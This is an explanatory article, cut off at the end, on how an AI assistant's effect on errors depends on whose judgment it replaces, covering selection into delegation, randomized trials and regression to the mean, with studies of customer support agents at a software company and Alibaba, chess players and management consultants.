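# Whose judgment an AI assistant replaces, and how that changes estimates of its safety

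## How the effect of an assistant depends on whose decision it replaces

AI assistants now draft replies to customers, suggest diagnoses, write code and answer questions that people would otherwise have handled alone. Whether this leads to more or fewer errors depends on how often the assistant is wrong and on how often those people would have been wrong without it on the decisions they hand over. People usually judge an assistant by counting its mistakes, which measures only the first of these.

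Service agents at Taobao, an online shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, answer customers by text chat, mostly about refunds, exchanges and late parcels. In early 2024, some of them received an assistant that reads the chat, identifies the customer's problem and proposes a solution. According to *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents can send the suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it. If one suggestion in ten is wrong and agents send them all unedited, the same assistant will reduce mistakes for an agent who misreads one problem in five but increase them for an agent who misreads one in twenty.

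*Delegation* means letting an AI system make or draft a decision that a person would otherwise have made, whether or not the person checks it. The *unaided error rate* is how often a given person would be wrong on a given kind of decision without AI, though they may still have other help, such as a search engine, a manual or a colleague. The *assisted error rate* is how often the final decision is wrong when that person uses AI, after any checking or editing. It depends on the person as well as the system, so two people with the same tool can have different assisted error rates.

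### The formula and a worked example

Divide the people who might use the tool into groups. For each group $g$, let $N_g$ be the number of decisions, $d_g$ the share the group delegates, $a_g$ the assisted error rate and $u_g$ the unaided one. Then

$$\text{change in errors} = \sum_g N_g \, d_g \,(a_g - u_g).$$

A negative total means that the tool reduces errors overall. Groups whose two error rates are equal add nothing to the total, and neither do decisions that nobody delegates. The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Weighting each error by the damage it does gives *net harm*, which is the harm AI adds minus the harm it prevents, compared with what would have happened without it. The formula also assumes that handing over one decision doesn't affect the others, which can be false if, for instance, an agent uses the minutes saved on one chat to handle three more at once.

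Suppose novices and experts each make 500 decisions. Without AI, novices are wrong 20% of the time and experts 5%, so there are 100 + 25 = 125 errors. A decision delegated to AI is wrong 10% of the time for both groups, so delegating every decision reduces errors by 25, to 100.

But people rarely delegate everything. If novices delegate 80% of their decisions and experts 20%, the novices hand over 400 decisions and make 40 fewer errors, while the experts hand over 100 and make 5 more. The net reduction is 35 errors, more than under full replacement, because the experts still make most of their own decisions, which they do better than the assistant. If the shares are swapped, the novices make only 10 fewer errors and the experts make 20 more, so the same assistant adds 10 errors overall.

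| Who delegates | Change in errors | Error rate of delegated decisions | Error rate of undelegated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, everything | 25 fewer | 10% | none left |
| Novices 80%, experts 20% | 35 fewer | 10% | 8% |
| Novices 20%, experts 80% | 10 more | 10% | 17% |

The last two columns are what an auditor would see in the firm's records, and in both cases they give the wrong impression of whether the tool helps. Delegated decisions look worse than the rest when the tool prevents 35 errors, and much better when it adds 10.

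The reason is *selection into delegation*, meaning that people who delegate differ systematically from people who don't, and the decisions they delegate differ from the ones they keep. The raw gap in error rates between delegated and undelegated decisions is therefore the sum of the tool's true effect on the delegated decisions and the difference that would have existed without the tool. In the helpful scenario, the delegated decisions would have had a 17% error rate without AI, since most came from novices. The tool cut that to 10%, an effect of −7 percentage points. But the undelegated decisions, made mostly by experts, had an 8% error rate, so the prior difference was +9 points and the tool appears to raise the error rate by 2 points. In the harmful scenario, the true effect is +2 points and the prior difference is −9, so the tool appears to lower the error rate by 7 points. Collecting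 more data would narrow the margin of error but would not remove this bias.

### Who delegates

Real settings resemble both scenarios. Ni and colleagues sorted agents at Alibaba into fifths by their customer ratings from before the assistant arrived. Agents in the lowest fifth used its suggestions in 39.3% of their chats, compared with 18.3% for agents in the highest fifth. A raw comparison of chats with and without the suggestions would therefore be biased against the assistant, because lower-rated agents used it more.

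After a game on the free chess site Lichess, a player can ask a superhuman chess program to grade every move. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed about 52,000 players and found that they requested this review after 21% of wins but only 11% of losses. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to review their losses. In a simple analysis, each earlier review of a lost game was associated with slightly more accurate play. This benefit disappeared once the researchers corrected for motivation, because the players who reviewed their losses would have improved anyway.

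That estimate of zero may not be reliable, because the correction needs a variable that changes how much people use the feature without affecting their play in any other way. One of the two variables chosen was whether the player had ever used the feature before, and keen players presumably discover it sooner. Reviewing a finished game also isn't delegation, since the program replaces none of the player's moves. The study's evidence about who chooses to use the feature is stronger, and it's enough to show that nobody can assume the bias runs in the same direction from one workplace to the next.

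Experts sometimes hand work to a system that does it worse because they misjudge the system's accuracy or their own. In the experiment behind *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were substantially more likely to hand a decision over. Delegating well also requires an accurate view of one's own error rate. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI delegated to humans efficiently, while humans misjudged what they knew and delegated poorly.

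Misjudgment isn't required, however. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who knows all the relevant probabilities and still delegates too much. The AI succeeds with probability $p_a$ and the worker with probability $p_w$. If the worker delegates, checking catches a share $\phi$ of the AI's errors, and the worker then redoes each of those tasks by hand. A delegated task therefore ends badly when the AI errs and the worker either misses the error or catches it and botches the repair:

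$$a = (1-p_a)(1-\phi\, p_w).$$

In their illustrative example, the AI is right 65% of the time ($p_a = 0.65$) and the worker 75% ($p_w = 0.75$), so the worker's unaided error rate is 25%. If the worker delegates and checks nothing, the error rate rises to 35%. If the worker catches half of the AI's errors, it falls to about 22%. Delegation breaks even when the worker catches roughly 38% of the AI's errors, so even when the AI is clearly worse than the worker, checking alone can determine whether delegation helps or hurts.

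Checking an assistant's work takes effort, and so does doing the task by hand. The worker weighs this effort against the chance of success, while the employer cares mostly about success, so delegation can benefit the worker and hurt the employer even when neither is mistaken. In the model, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, which means the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. Of two workers with almost the same skill at spotting errors, one may delegate everything and the other nothing. The model optimistically assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, but real people also overrule good advice.

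### Which decisions they delegate

People differ from one another, but each person also chooses among tasks, and a group's average can hide that choice entirely.

The experts' 5% error rate could be an average over 400 routine decisions with a 1% error rate and 100 hard ones with a 21% error rate, which gives 4 + 21 = 25 errors in 500 decisions. If the experts delegate the 100 hard decisions and the assisted error rate is 10%, they make 11 fewer errors. If they instead delegate 100 routine decisions at the same assisted error rate, they make 9 more. The experts, their average error rate and the 20% share delegated are the same in both cases. The formula therefore holds only if each group is a kind of person paired with a kind of task, and $u_g$ is the error rate on the decisions that group delegates.

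The assisted error rate shifts with the task as well, since a case that is hard for the expert may also be hard for the AI. The evidence is mixed on whether people rely on AI mainly where it performs well. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on AI more for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which uses agent configurations from the code-sharing site GitHub, concludes that people delegate to AI agents mostly when current tools can already handle the work. Both findings may be true, because answering one hard question with an adviser at hand is different from deciding which part of a job is worth automating, and the GitHub data come from early adopters.

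A system can look far more capable when users choose its tasks than it does on a fixed test. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published such a comparison in January 2026. On a fixed set of tasks from the evaluation organization METR, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks of about 2 hours. Among customers who used Claude through its programming interface, the success rate was 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours, and on the Claude.ai website it was 50% for tasks of about 19 hours. Anthropic explains the gap by saying that users break big tasks into steps and correct the model along the way, and that they bring tasks they already expect to work. The first is a real benefit of working with a person and the second is a selection effect, but the figures alone don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

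### What random assignment fixes

The standard remedy is to choose at random who is offered the assistant. If a random half of the novices and a random half of the experts are offered it, the people with the offer and the people without it have the same mix of skill, motivation and difficult cases. In the helpful scenario above, the error rate would be 12.5% in the half without the assistant and 9% in the half with it. This works even if nobody knows who is a novice. The comparison is between everyone who was offered the assistant, including those who never used it, and everyone who was not.

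That comparison gives the *effect of access*, which is the average change caused by offering people the tool, whether or not they use it. Economists call this the intention-to-treat effect. The *effect of use*, or local average treatment effect, is the change caused by using the tool among people who use it because it was offered. In the simplest case, it equals the effect of access divided by the increase in use that the offer produced. In the example, access changes the error rate by −3.5 points and people delegate half of all decisions, so the effect of use is −7 points, which matches the true effect on the delegated decisions.

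Alibaba ran such a lottery among 5,940 fairly new agents, and 2,895 of them got the assistant for four weeks. Of those, 17.9% never used it. Ni and colleagues estimate that access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, while going from no use to use in every chat raised them by 0.184. Dividing the first number by the second implies that access raised use by about 23 percentage points. Because the second estimate is more than four times the first, readers who saw only one of them could come away with very different impressions of the tool's effect.

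The second estimate requires more assumptions. The lottery must be fair, and the offer must change use without putting anyone off the tool. Those assumptions are easy to accept here. The assumption that the offer affects ratings *only* through use is harder to accept. The researchers counted a chat as "use" if the agent sent a suggestion or copied and edited it. An agent who read the suggestion, learned what the problem was and typed a reply from scratch counted as a non-user. If that happened often, the estimated effect of use is too high, because it attributes the benefits of merely reading suggestions to the recorded uses. The researchers found no significant effect on agents who never used the tool, which is reassuring about those agents but less so about agents who used some suggestions and only glanced at others.

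Neither number can be used to predict what would happen if a manager made the tool compulsory. In the harmful scenario, the effect of use is +2 points, so the people who choose to delegate make more errors. But full replacement would lower the overall error rate by 2.5 points, because the tool would also replace the judgment of novices who had been making their own decisions. The effect of use describes only the people and decisions that the offer affected. People may have good or bad reasons for ignoring a voluntary tool, and the experiment doesn't show which.

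Random assignment also can't correct for selection that happens before it. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which is selection by person. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason, which is selection by task. One said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

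Both kinds of selection remove cases where people expect AI to help most, so METR thinks its estimate probably understates the speedup. The comparison is still fair for the tasks that were randomized, but those tasks are less and less representative of the work developers most want AI for. METR has considered randomizing developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the selection of tasks but worsen the selection of people, because anyone unwilling to give up AI on some tasks will be even less willing to give it up on all of them.

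### Regression to the mean

Several studies in the following sections report that weak performers gain most from AI. There is good reason to expect this, since people who make more errors have more errors to correct. But a statistical effect produces the same pattern even when the tool does nothing.

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of people chosen for an unusually bad or good first score to score closer to average the next time, even without any intervention. Francis Galton described it over a century ago in the heights of families. On average, tall parents had children shorter than themselves and short parents had taller ones, according to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*. The same happens with any score that depends partly on skill and partly on luck.

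In a hypothetical group of 200 workers, half have a true skill of 70 points and half have 90. On each test, luck adds or subtracts 10 points with equal chance. On the first test, 50 workers score 60, 100 score 80, and 50 score 100. Everyone who scored 60 has a true skill of 70 and had bad luck, so that group will average 70 on a second test. Everyone who scored 100 has a true skill of 90 and had good luck, so that group will average 90. The middle group will average 80 again.

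If workers receive a useless AI tool between the two tests, it will seem to raise the weakest workers' scores by 10 points and lower the best workers' scores by 10. The workers' true skills will be as far apart as before, but the tool will appear to have narrowed the gap. The correlation between first score and improvement will be −0.5, which would look like a solid finding in a published table.

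This has misled people about real programs. In Camden, New Jersey, a widely praised program sent nurses and social workers to patients with very frequent hospital stays. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 such patients to the program or to ordinary care. Comparing the program's patients before and after enrollment suggested a 38-percentage-point fall in admissions. But patients in ordinary care improved about as much, because people had entered the study at their worst and most such periods pass. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the program group were back in hospital, against 61.7% of the control group.

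A control group solves the problem only if the comparison is between people with the same starting scores, such as low scorers who got the tool and low scorers who did not. In the example of the 200 workers, the average change across everyone is zero, so subtracting a mixed control group's average change from the low scorers' gain leaves the illusory 10 points in place.

Where there is no such group, researchers can at least avoid using the same score twice. If they use one unaided result both to rank a person and to calculate that person's gain, a single unlucky case lowers the measured ability and inflates the measured improvement. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, avoided this in data on 227 radiologists by measuring each one's ability on every unaided case except the one used to calculate the gain. Less accurate radiologists still tended to gain more, though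 on accuracy alone the link narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026), children made up stories with and without an AI system, and those whose unaided stories were weaker tended to gain more from AI (a correlation of −0.73). The researchers checked this result by using some raters' scores for the baseline and other raters' scores for the gain. This removes the effect of individual raters' quirks, but if a child happened to do badly that day, every rater still scored the same weak story. Using separate performances for the baseline and the gain is a stronger check, and the study accepts that only a separate test beforehand could fully rule out regression to the mean.

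## Customer support agents at a software company and at Alibaba

Two large studies measured how an AI assistant affects customer support agents of different skill. One followed a gradual rollout at a software company, and the other used the Alibaba lottery described above. Both found large gains for the weakest agents and slightly worse service from the best. The average results are fairly secure, but the differences by skill are less secure because both studies ranked agents by past performance, which depends partly on luck.

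### A staggered rollout

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answer technical questions for a large American maker of business software. The customers are small firms in the United States, and most of the agents work in the Philippines. A typical chat lasts 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what has gone wrong. Chats go to whichever agent is free, so good agents don't get harder customers.

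The assistant ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT models, about two years before ChatGPT came out. It read the chat and offered the agent possible replies and links to internal documentation, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers trained it on past chats labeled with whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took and whether the firm rated that agent a top performer. It offered nothing when it had too little training data for a question, so 30% to 40% of chats got no suggestions even in normal operation.

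Agents got access only after a three-hour training session. Just two people taught these sessions, and the firm had bought a limited number of licences. Managers chose who went and when, and they avoided sending a whole team at once. Teammates therefore started in different months, mostly between autumn 2020 and the following winter, and 1,636 agents eventually had the tool. The study uses these differences in timing. For agent $i$ in month $t$, it estimates

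$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \epsilon_{it},$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of issues the agent solves per hour and $AI_{it}$ is 1 once the agent has access and 0 before. The term $\delta_t$ absorbs whatever affects everyone in a given month, such as tax season. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs each agent's usual level, $X_{it}$ accounts for months of experience and $\epsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. The effect of access is $\beta$.

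These corrections matter because managers did not choose at random which agents got the assistant. Agents who later got it already solved 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never did. With the assistant, they solved 2.5. Simply comparing agents who had the assistant with those who never got it would therefore show a gain of 0.8 issues an hour. Correcting for month and location cuts this to 0.47, correcting for each agent's usual level cuts it to 0.37, and correcting for experience leaves 0.30, which is the study's headline gain of 15%.

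Other statistical methods designed for staggered rollouts give gains from 0.22 to 0.58 issues an hour, or roughly 11% to 29%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The firm had also run a small randomized pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers could not find out who had been in its control group. They therefore compared the 22 pilot agents who got the tool with all agents who did not yet have it, and found a gain of 0.20 issues an hour.

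Most of the improvement was in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled 0.37 more of them per hour, partly by running several at once. The share of issues solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from no change, and customers' survey scores stayed the same. If an unsolved issue counts as an error, the error rate was about the same with and without AI assistance, at a little under one in five. Customers became more polite in their messages and asked to speak to a manager almost a quarter less often.

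### Who gained at the software company

To measure skill, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents on speed, share of issues solved and customer satisfaction, and averaged the ranks over three months. They sorted agents into fifths by their skill when they got access to the AI assistant. With access, the weakest fifth solved 0.53 more issues an hour, a 36% increase. The three middle groups gained between 0.26 and 0.32, and the best fifth gained 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The best agents also had small but statistically significant declines in the share of issues solved and in customer satisfaction.

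Part of the weakest agents' gain may be regression to the mean, since some of them presumably had a bad few months before they got the tool. The statistical analysis can't separate this from the tool's effect, because the researchers assigned a skill group only to agents who got the tool. The analysis therefore compares weak agents who had the tool with all agents who lacked it, rather than with equally weak ones. As the example of the 200 workers showed, a control group of mixed skill doesn't remove the apparent gain that regression to the mean produces.

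The researchers checked for regression to the mean by plotting output after access for the best, middle and weakest thirds of agents. Output rose in all three groups, whereas regression to the mean should have lowered it in the best third. This is a weak test, because agents improve with experience and that improvement could hide a fall. But luck should matter less here than in many studies, because a typical agent handles several hundred chats in three months, enough for good and bad luck to partly cancel out.

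Comparing agents by experience tests the pattern without relying on a performance score. Agents with less than a month in the job resolved 0.71 more issues an hour with the tool, and those with more than a year resolved 0.03 more. But newcomers improve quickly even without AI, and the controls listed for this estimate include the calendar month and the agent's skill group but not growing experience. Some of the newcomers' measured gain may therefore be ordinary learning.

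Comparing agents with equal experience avoids the problem of luck in a ranking, so it provides the study's best evidence that less capable agents benefit more. Agents who never had the assistant started by resolving about 1.8 issues an hour and took 8 to 10 months to reach 2.5. Agents who had it from their first month reached 2.5 after two months. Agents who received it in their fifth month had been improving at the same pace as those who never had it, and then improved faster. Managers' choices could still have played some part in these differences.

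### Whether the assistant spreads good habits

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passes on what good agents know but nobody has written down. The firm's best agents, for instance, ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. A model trained on their chats can learn such habits and suggest them to weaker agents. The best agents would gain little from the tool because it mostly suggests what they already do.

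The agents' writing changed as this account predicts. The researchers scored how similar two agents' messages were in meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The similarity between the best and weakest fifths of agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 after they got the assistant, and the weakest agents changed their writing more. An agent's messages from before access scored about 0.67 against the same agent's messages from other months. But agents would also sound more alike if they pasted in the same suggestions without learning anything.

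Software outages can show whether agents have learned from the AI's suggestions or only copied them, because agents who have learned better habits should stay fast without the suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that agents were barely faster than before in outages soon after they got access, but clearly faster in later ones, especially if they had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

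The monthly figures are less consistent. In outages seven months after access, chats were 8.5 minutes shorter than just before access, but in outages five months after access they were 0.8 minutes longer, which is well within the margin of error. The same regression shows that chats were getting shorter before agents had the tool. About ten months before access, chats took 2 minutes longer than just before access, and 3.4 minutes longer for agents who went on to follow suggestions closely. Agents who were already speeding up would have been faster in a later outage anyway. They may well have learned from the assistant, but the outages are weak evidence that they did.

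The results by topic are better evidence of where help is useful. The assistant cut chat times by about 10% for the most common problems, 14% for moderately rare ones and 11% for the rarest. Even a novice can handle common problems such as password resets, and the model has little training data on the rarest, such as unusual tax questions. The assistant helps most with the problems in between, where the model has enough data and the agent has little practice. Among topics that were equally common overall, it cut chat times by 15% for the problems a given agent had met least often and by 10% for the ones that agent knew best. The gain therefore depends on how weak the particular person is at the particular task, as the formula in the previous section implies.

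Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month increased the number of issues they resolved per hour by 0.21, and the fifth who followed the most increased it by 0.43. Following more suggestions may not have caused the larger gain, because agents chose how many to follow, and those who found the suggestions most useful may have followed more of them. Agents also count as following a suggestion if they type something very similar. A model trained to imitate good agents will often suggest what a good agent was about to write, so this measure overstates how often suggestions changed what agents wrote.

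This makes the best agents' small decline in quality hard to explain. They followed suggestions about as often as other agents did, and more often over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted them or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Because the model learns from their chats, its suggestions could also get worse in the long run. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that it is unclear whether these agents relied on the tool too much or failed to adapt its suggestions to their own expertise.

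### What the lottery at Alibaba measured

Alibaba's trial has two advantages over the rollout, because the company randomly chose which agents got the assistant and recorded each time they used it. The work is also different. An average chat lasts under 8 minutes, and an agent handles between two and three at once. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, and for about four months on average. The "best" agents are therefore talented beginners, and none has the experience of the software company's veterans.

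Ni and colleagues found that access to the assistant at Alibaba cut the time needed to identify a customer's issue by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings. But about 38% of chats led to another contact over the same issue within three days, and access did not change that share on average. Repeat contacts are the closest thing in the data to errors, and the average effect on them was also close to nil at the software company. The researchers point out that the assistant helped agents diagnose and explain problems, while company rules still limited which solutions they could offer.

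Agents who never used the assistant had almost the same small estimated gain in ratings (0.039 points) as everyone who was offered it (0.042 points), which is puzzling. The estimate for non-users was not statistically significant and had a wide margin of error, so it is compatible with no effect and also with an effect as large as the average.

Ni and colleagues also estimated both kinds of effect for each fifth of agents.

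| Agents by earlier rating | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Effect of access on rating | Effect of use on rating | Effect of use × usage | Raw rating of agents with access, before and during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 39.3% | +0.812 | +2.144 | +0.84 | 2.184 → 2.981 |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.185 | +0.636 | +0.16 | 2.881 → 3.145 |
| Middle | 21.9% | +0.076 | +0.321 | +0.07 | 3.271 → 3.406 |
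| Fourth | 18.0% | −0.024 | −0.126 | −0.02 | 3.637 → 3.666 |
| Best fifth | 18.3% | −0.283 | −1.514 | −0.28 | 4.008 → 3.846 |

The effect of use is the effect if agents used a suggestion in every chat. Multiplying it by the share of chats in which they did use one should give the effect of access, and the products are close to the estimates. For the weakest fifth of agents, 2.144 × 0.393 is 0.84, and the estimated effect of access is 0.812. For the best fifth, −1.514 × 0.183 is −0.28, and the estimate is −0.283.

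This agreement suggests the arithmetic is right but adds no independent evidence. Nobody in the control group could use the assistant, so the researchers in effect divided the effect of access by the usage rate to get the effect of use. Multiplying by that rate again returns roughly the effect of access they started with, including any error in it.

The estimated effects of use are also too large to take literally. Adding 2.144 points to the weakest agents' earlier average would give them 4.33, well above the best agents' 4.01. Subtracting 1.514 from the best agents' average would leave them at 2.49, closer to the weakest fifth than to the middle. A tool that proposes a diagnosis and a next step is unlikely to reverse the ranking of the whole workforce. Either the effect doesn't grow in proportion to use, or something besides the assistant is inflating the estimates for both the weakest and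 the best agents.

Ni and colleagues also compared the type of issue in each suggestion, such as a refund or an exchange, with the type that the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The weakest agents used 40.4% of the suggestions that matched and 37.0% of those that didn't, while the best agents used 19.7% and 15.5%. The researchers classified suggestions by keyword and counted many vague ones as mismatches, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the assistant was wrong. Still, neither group seems to have been very good at delegating only the chats that the assistant understood.

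Agents' own accounts of when they delegate may be unreliable too. In a survey five months after the trial, 67% said they tended to follow the assistant when they were busy, but during the trial they had used it slightly less when they had more chats open.

### Why service from the best agents might get worse

Access lowered the best fifth's ratings by 0.283 points and raised their share of dissatisfied customers by 7 percentage points. Their customers were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same issue within three days, and no other group had a significant increase. The increase in repeat contacts matters most because it suggests that some problems went unsolved, not just that customers liked the replies less. But it is weak evidence that the best agents fared worse than the weakest, because the estimated difference between those two fifths is also 0.9 points, with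 a standard error of 0.8.

Ni and colleagues think the best agents began to divide their attention differently. The assistant speeds up the opening of a chat, which could free an agent to turn to another customer. The researchers measured the time from a message in one chat until the agent returned to that chat after writing in another. They estimate that going from never using the assistant to using it constantly lengthened this time by 26.9% for the best agents. The time did not increase for any other group.

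The delays came late in the chat, after the assistant's part was over. If they used the assistant constantly, the best agents would take 16.8% longer to reply while resolving the issue and 19.0% longer while confirming that all was well. Almost all the additional repeat contacts came within ten minutes of the chat, which is consistent with customers giving up waiting and starting again.

The researchers tested four rival explanations:

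- **Harder cases or worse suggestions.** Refunds made up about 77% of chats in every group, and suggestions matched the recorded issue about equally often. But these categories are broad. Alibaba's system uses past performance when it assigns customers, so the best agents could still get harder refunds.
- **Too much reliance on the tool.** The best agents used suggestions less than half as often as the weakest, and they were at least as selective about which ones they used.
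- **Time lost judging suggestions.** The best agents took 6.4 seconds to decide, compared with 7.7 for the weakest, and their replies did not slow down in the opening stage, when suggestions appear.
- **A heavier workload.** The best agents with the assistant had no more chats open, and handled no more in total, than the best agents without it.

Of these, the evidence against a heavier workload is the most convincing because it compares similar cases. The evidence against excessive reliance is weaker than it looks, because an agent who uses few suggestions can still be harmed by them, especially if the agent would have written a better reply.

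A larger problem with the chat-switching explanation is that the measured change seems too small. In chats from before the trial, ratings were lower when agents were away longer. If that relationship is causal, a 26.9% increase in time away would lower a rating by about 0.05 points, less than a twentieth of the 1.5-point fall estimated for constant use of the tool. At the rate the best agents actually used it, time away increases by only about 4%, or roughly 8 seconds in an average chat.

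The relationship between absences and ratings could understate the damage, since agents may leave a chat mainly when the customer needs little from them, but it would have to understate it by a very large factor. Ni and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with disrupted work, not as proof of a single cause. How people divide their attention will matter more if their role shrinks to supervision. A few months later, Taobao began testing an AI agent that answers customers directly while a human monitors it and steps in when needed, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

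### How much of the Alibaba pattern could be luck

Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, but it is not among the four rival explanations. The researchers ranked agents by their ratings in one four-week period and measured the change from that period to the next. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, or about 37 per agent before the trial. Individual ratings vary so much that luck alone would typically move a 37-rating average by 0.3 points. The weakest fifth must therefore include some ordinary agents who had a bad month.

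The lottery could solve this problem completely if the researchers compared agents with and without the assistant within each fifth. The published regression doesn't appear to do this. Its listed controls are an effect for each agent, an effect for each day and a few features of the agent's recent work. All five groups share the same day effects, and none of the controls allows for a separate trend in the weakest agents' ratings. As described, the regression compares the weakest agents who had the assistant with the general trend among all agents, so the control group is again mixed. Elsewhere, Ni and colleagues write that the lottery compares the best agents who got the assistant with the best who did not. The lottery makes that comparison possible, but a regression with only the listed controls wouldn't produce it.

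The raw ratings suggest the same thing. The weakest agents with access rose from 2.184 to 2.981, a gain of 0.797, while the estimated effect of access is 0.812. If that estimate is right, these agents would have lost about 0.015 points without the assistant, so agents selected for a terrible month would have had another just as bad. The best agents' ratings fell by 0.162, and the estimated effect was −0.283, which implies that without the assistant their ratings would have risen by about 0.12 after an already excellent month. Regression to the mean predicts that, without the assistant, the weakest agents' ratings would rise and the best agents' ratings would fall.

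The paper doesn't report how the weakest control agents' ratings changed, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 0.812 is real. Regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern, quite possibly a large part. It could also explain some of the increase in repeat contacts among the best agents. A month of unusually easy customers brings high ratings and few repeat contacts, and both would return to normal afterwards. The effect on repeat contacts should be weaker, though, because the researchers did not use them to rank agents.

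A second reason for concern is that the five effects of access have a simple average of +0.153, more than three times the overall estimate of +0.042. The two figures are consistent only if the weakest agents, who contribute nearly all of the gain, make up much less than a fifth of the data. If the other four groups have equal weight, the weakest agents must make up about 6% or 7%.

That is plausible, because the usage rates also imply that these agents handled few chats. The usage rate across all chats by agents with access was 21.5%, much closer to the rates of the four stronger groups than to the weakest group's 39.3%. An average that low means the weakest fifth handled at most about 16% of the chats, or about 3% if the other groups handled equal shares.

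The averages can agree if the weakest agents handled only 3% of chats, but then each of them received perhaps five or six ratings in four weeks. Luck would typically move an average of so few ratings by more than 0.7 points, which is nearly as large as the entire gain credited to the assistant. Agents with very few ratings are also the most likely to rank at the bottom by chance and improve the following month.

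This weakness doesn't affect the overall gain of 0.042, because luck in the earlier ratings cancels out between the two randomized groups. It affects only the estimates of which agents gained and which lost. Alibaba should be able to settle this with data the researchers already have, since they compared the workloads of agents with and without the assistant within each fifth. Comparing ratings the same way would show whether the weakest agents improved because of the assistant or would have improved without it.

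## Business advice for management consultants and for small firms in Kenya

Most customer support chats are about a few kinds of problems, such as late parcels or software faults. In 2023, two groups of researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to people with much more varied problems. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a large international firm, wrote better product plans with it, but in a second experiment it made consultants more likely to recommend the wrong strategy. In Kenya, a GPT-4 adviser seems to have helped small business owners who were already doing well, while struggling owners did worse, the reverse of the pattern in customer support.

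### Two tasks for consultants

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023; revised journal version 2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. They randomly assigned 385 to plan a new product and 373 to work on a strategy case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, to measure their skill. The researchers then randomly gave each consultant no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with videos and documents giving an overview of how to write prompts.

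The consultants had reason to try hard, because the firm told supervisors who the top 20% were, and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counts toward annual bonuses. Of those who had GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once, so the effect of having access is almost the same as the effect of using it here.

In the product experiment, consultants imagined working for a footwear company and had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions. Tasks included proposing shoes for neglected markets, dividing customers into segments and writing a press release. Graders who did not know who had used AI marked each answer from 1 to 10. According to the published version, consultants without AI averaged 4.4. GPT-4 alone raised this average by 30%, and GPT-4 with the overview raised it by 34%. Consultants with GPT-4 also completed about 12% more questions and reached the last one about 25% sooner.

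Specialists in shoe design later regraded the answers and found slightly larger gains. But when design graders judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gains were 12% and 14%. Different consultants' ideas also became more alike.

In the strategy experiment, the head of a fictional clothing company wanted to know which of its three brands to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants had an hour to write a memo using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The case had one right answer. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews pointed to a different conclusion. The researchers adjusted the case until GPT-4 got it wrong when given the instructions and the files.

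| Strategy case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the memo (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The error rate was 15.5% without AI, 29.4% with GPT-4 and 40% with GPT-4 and the overview. On balance, about one in six consultants who would have been right without AI got the answer wrong with GPT-4, and nearly three in ten did with GPT-4 and the overview. The difference between the two AI groups is only marginally significant, so the overview may not have caused any additional errors.

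These figures come from a single case that Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed to make GPT-4 fail, so they don't show how often it harmed consulting work in general. The researchers write that it was difficult to find a task where consultants would consistently outperform the model. Estimating the net effect on a consultant's working week would require knowing how often such cases come up, which neither experiment measured.

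### Why GPT-4 helped with one task and hurt with the other

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm. The frontier is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. A consultant who has just seen GPT-4 write an excellent press release has little reason to expect it to misread a spreadsheet.

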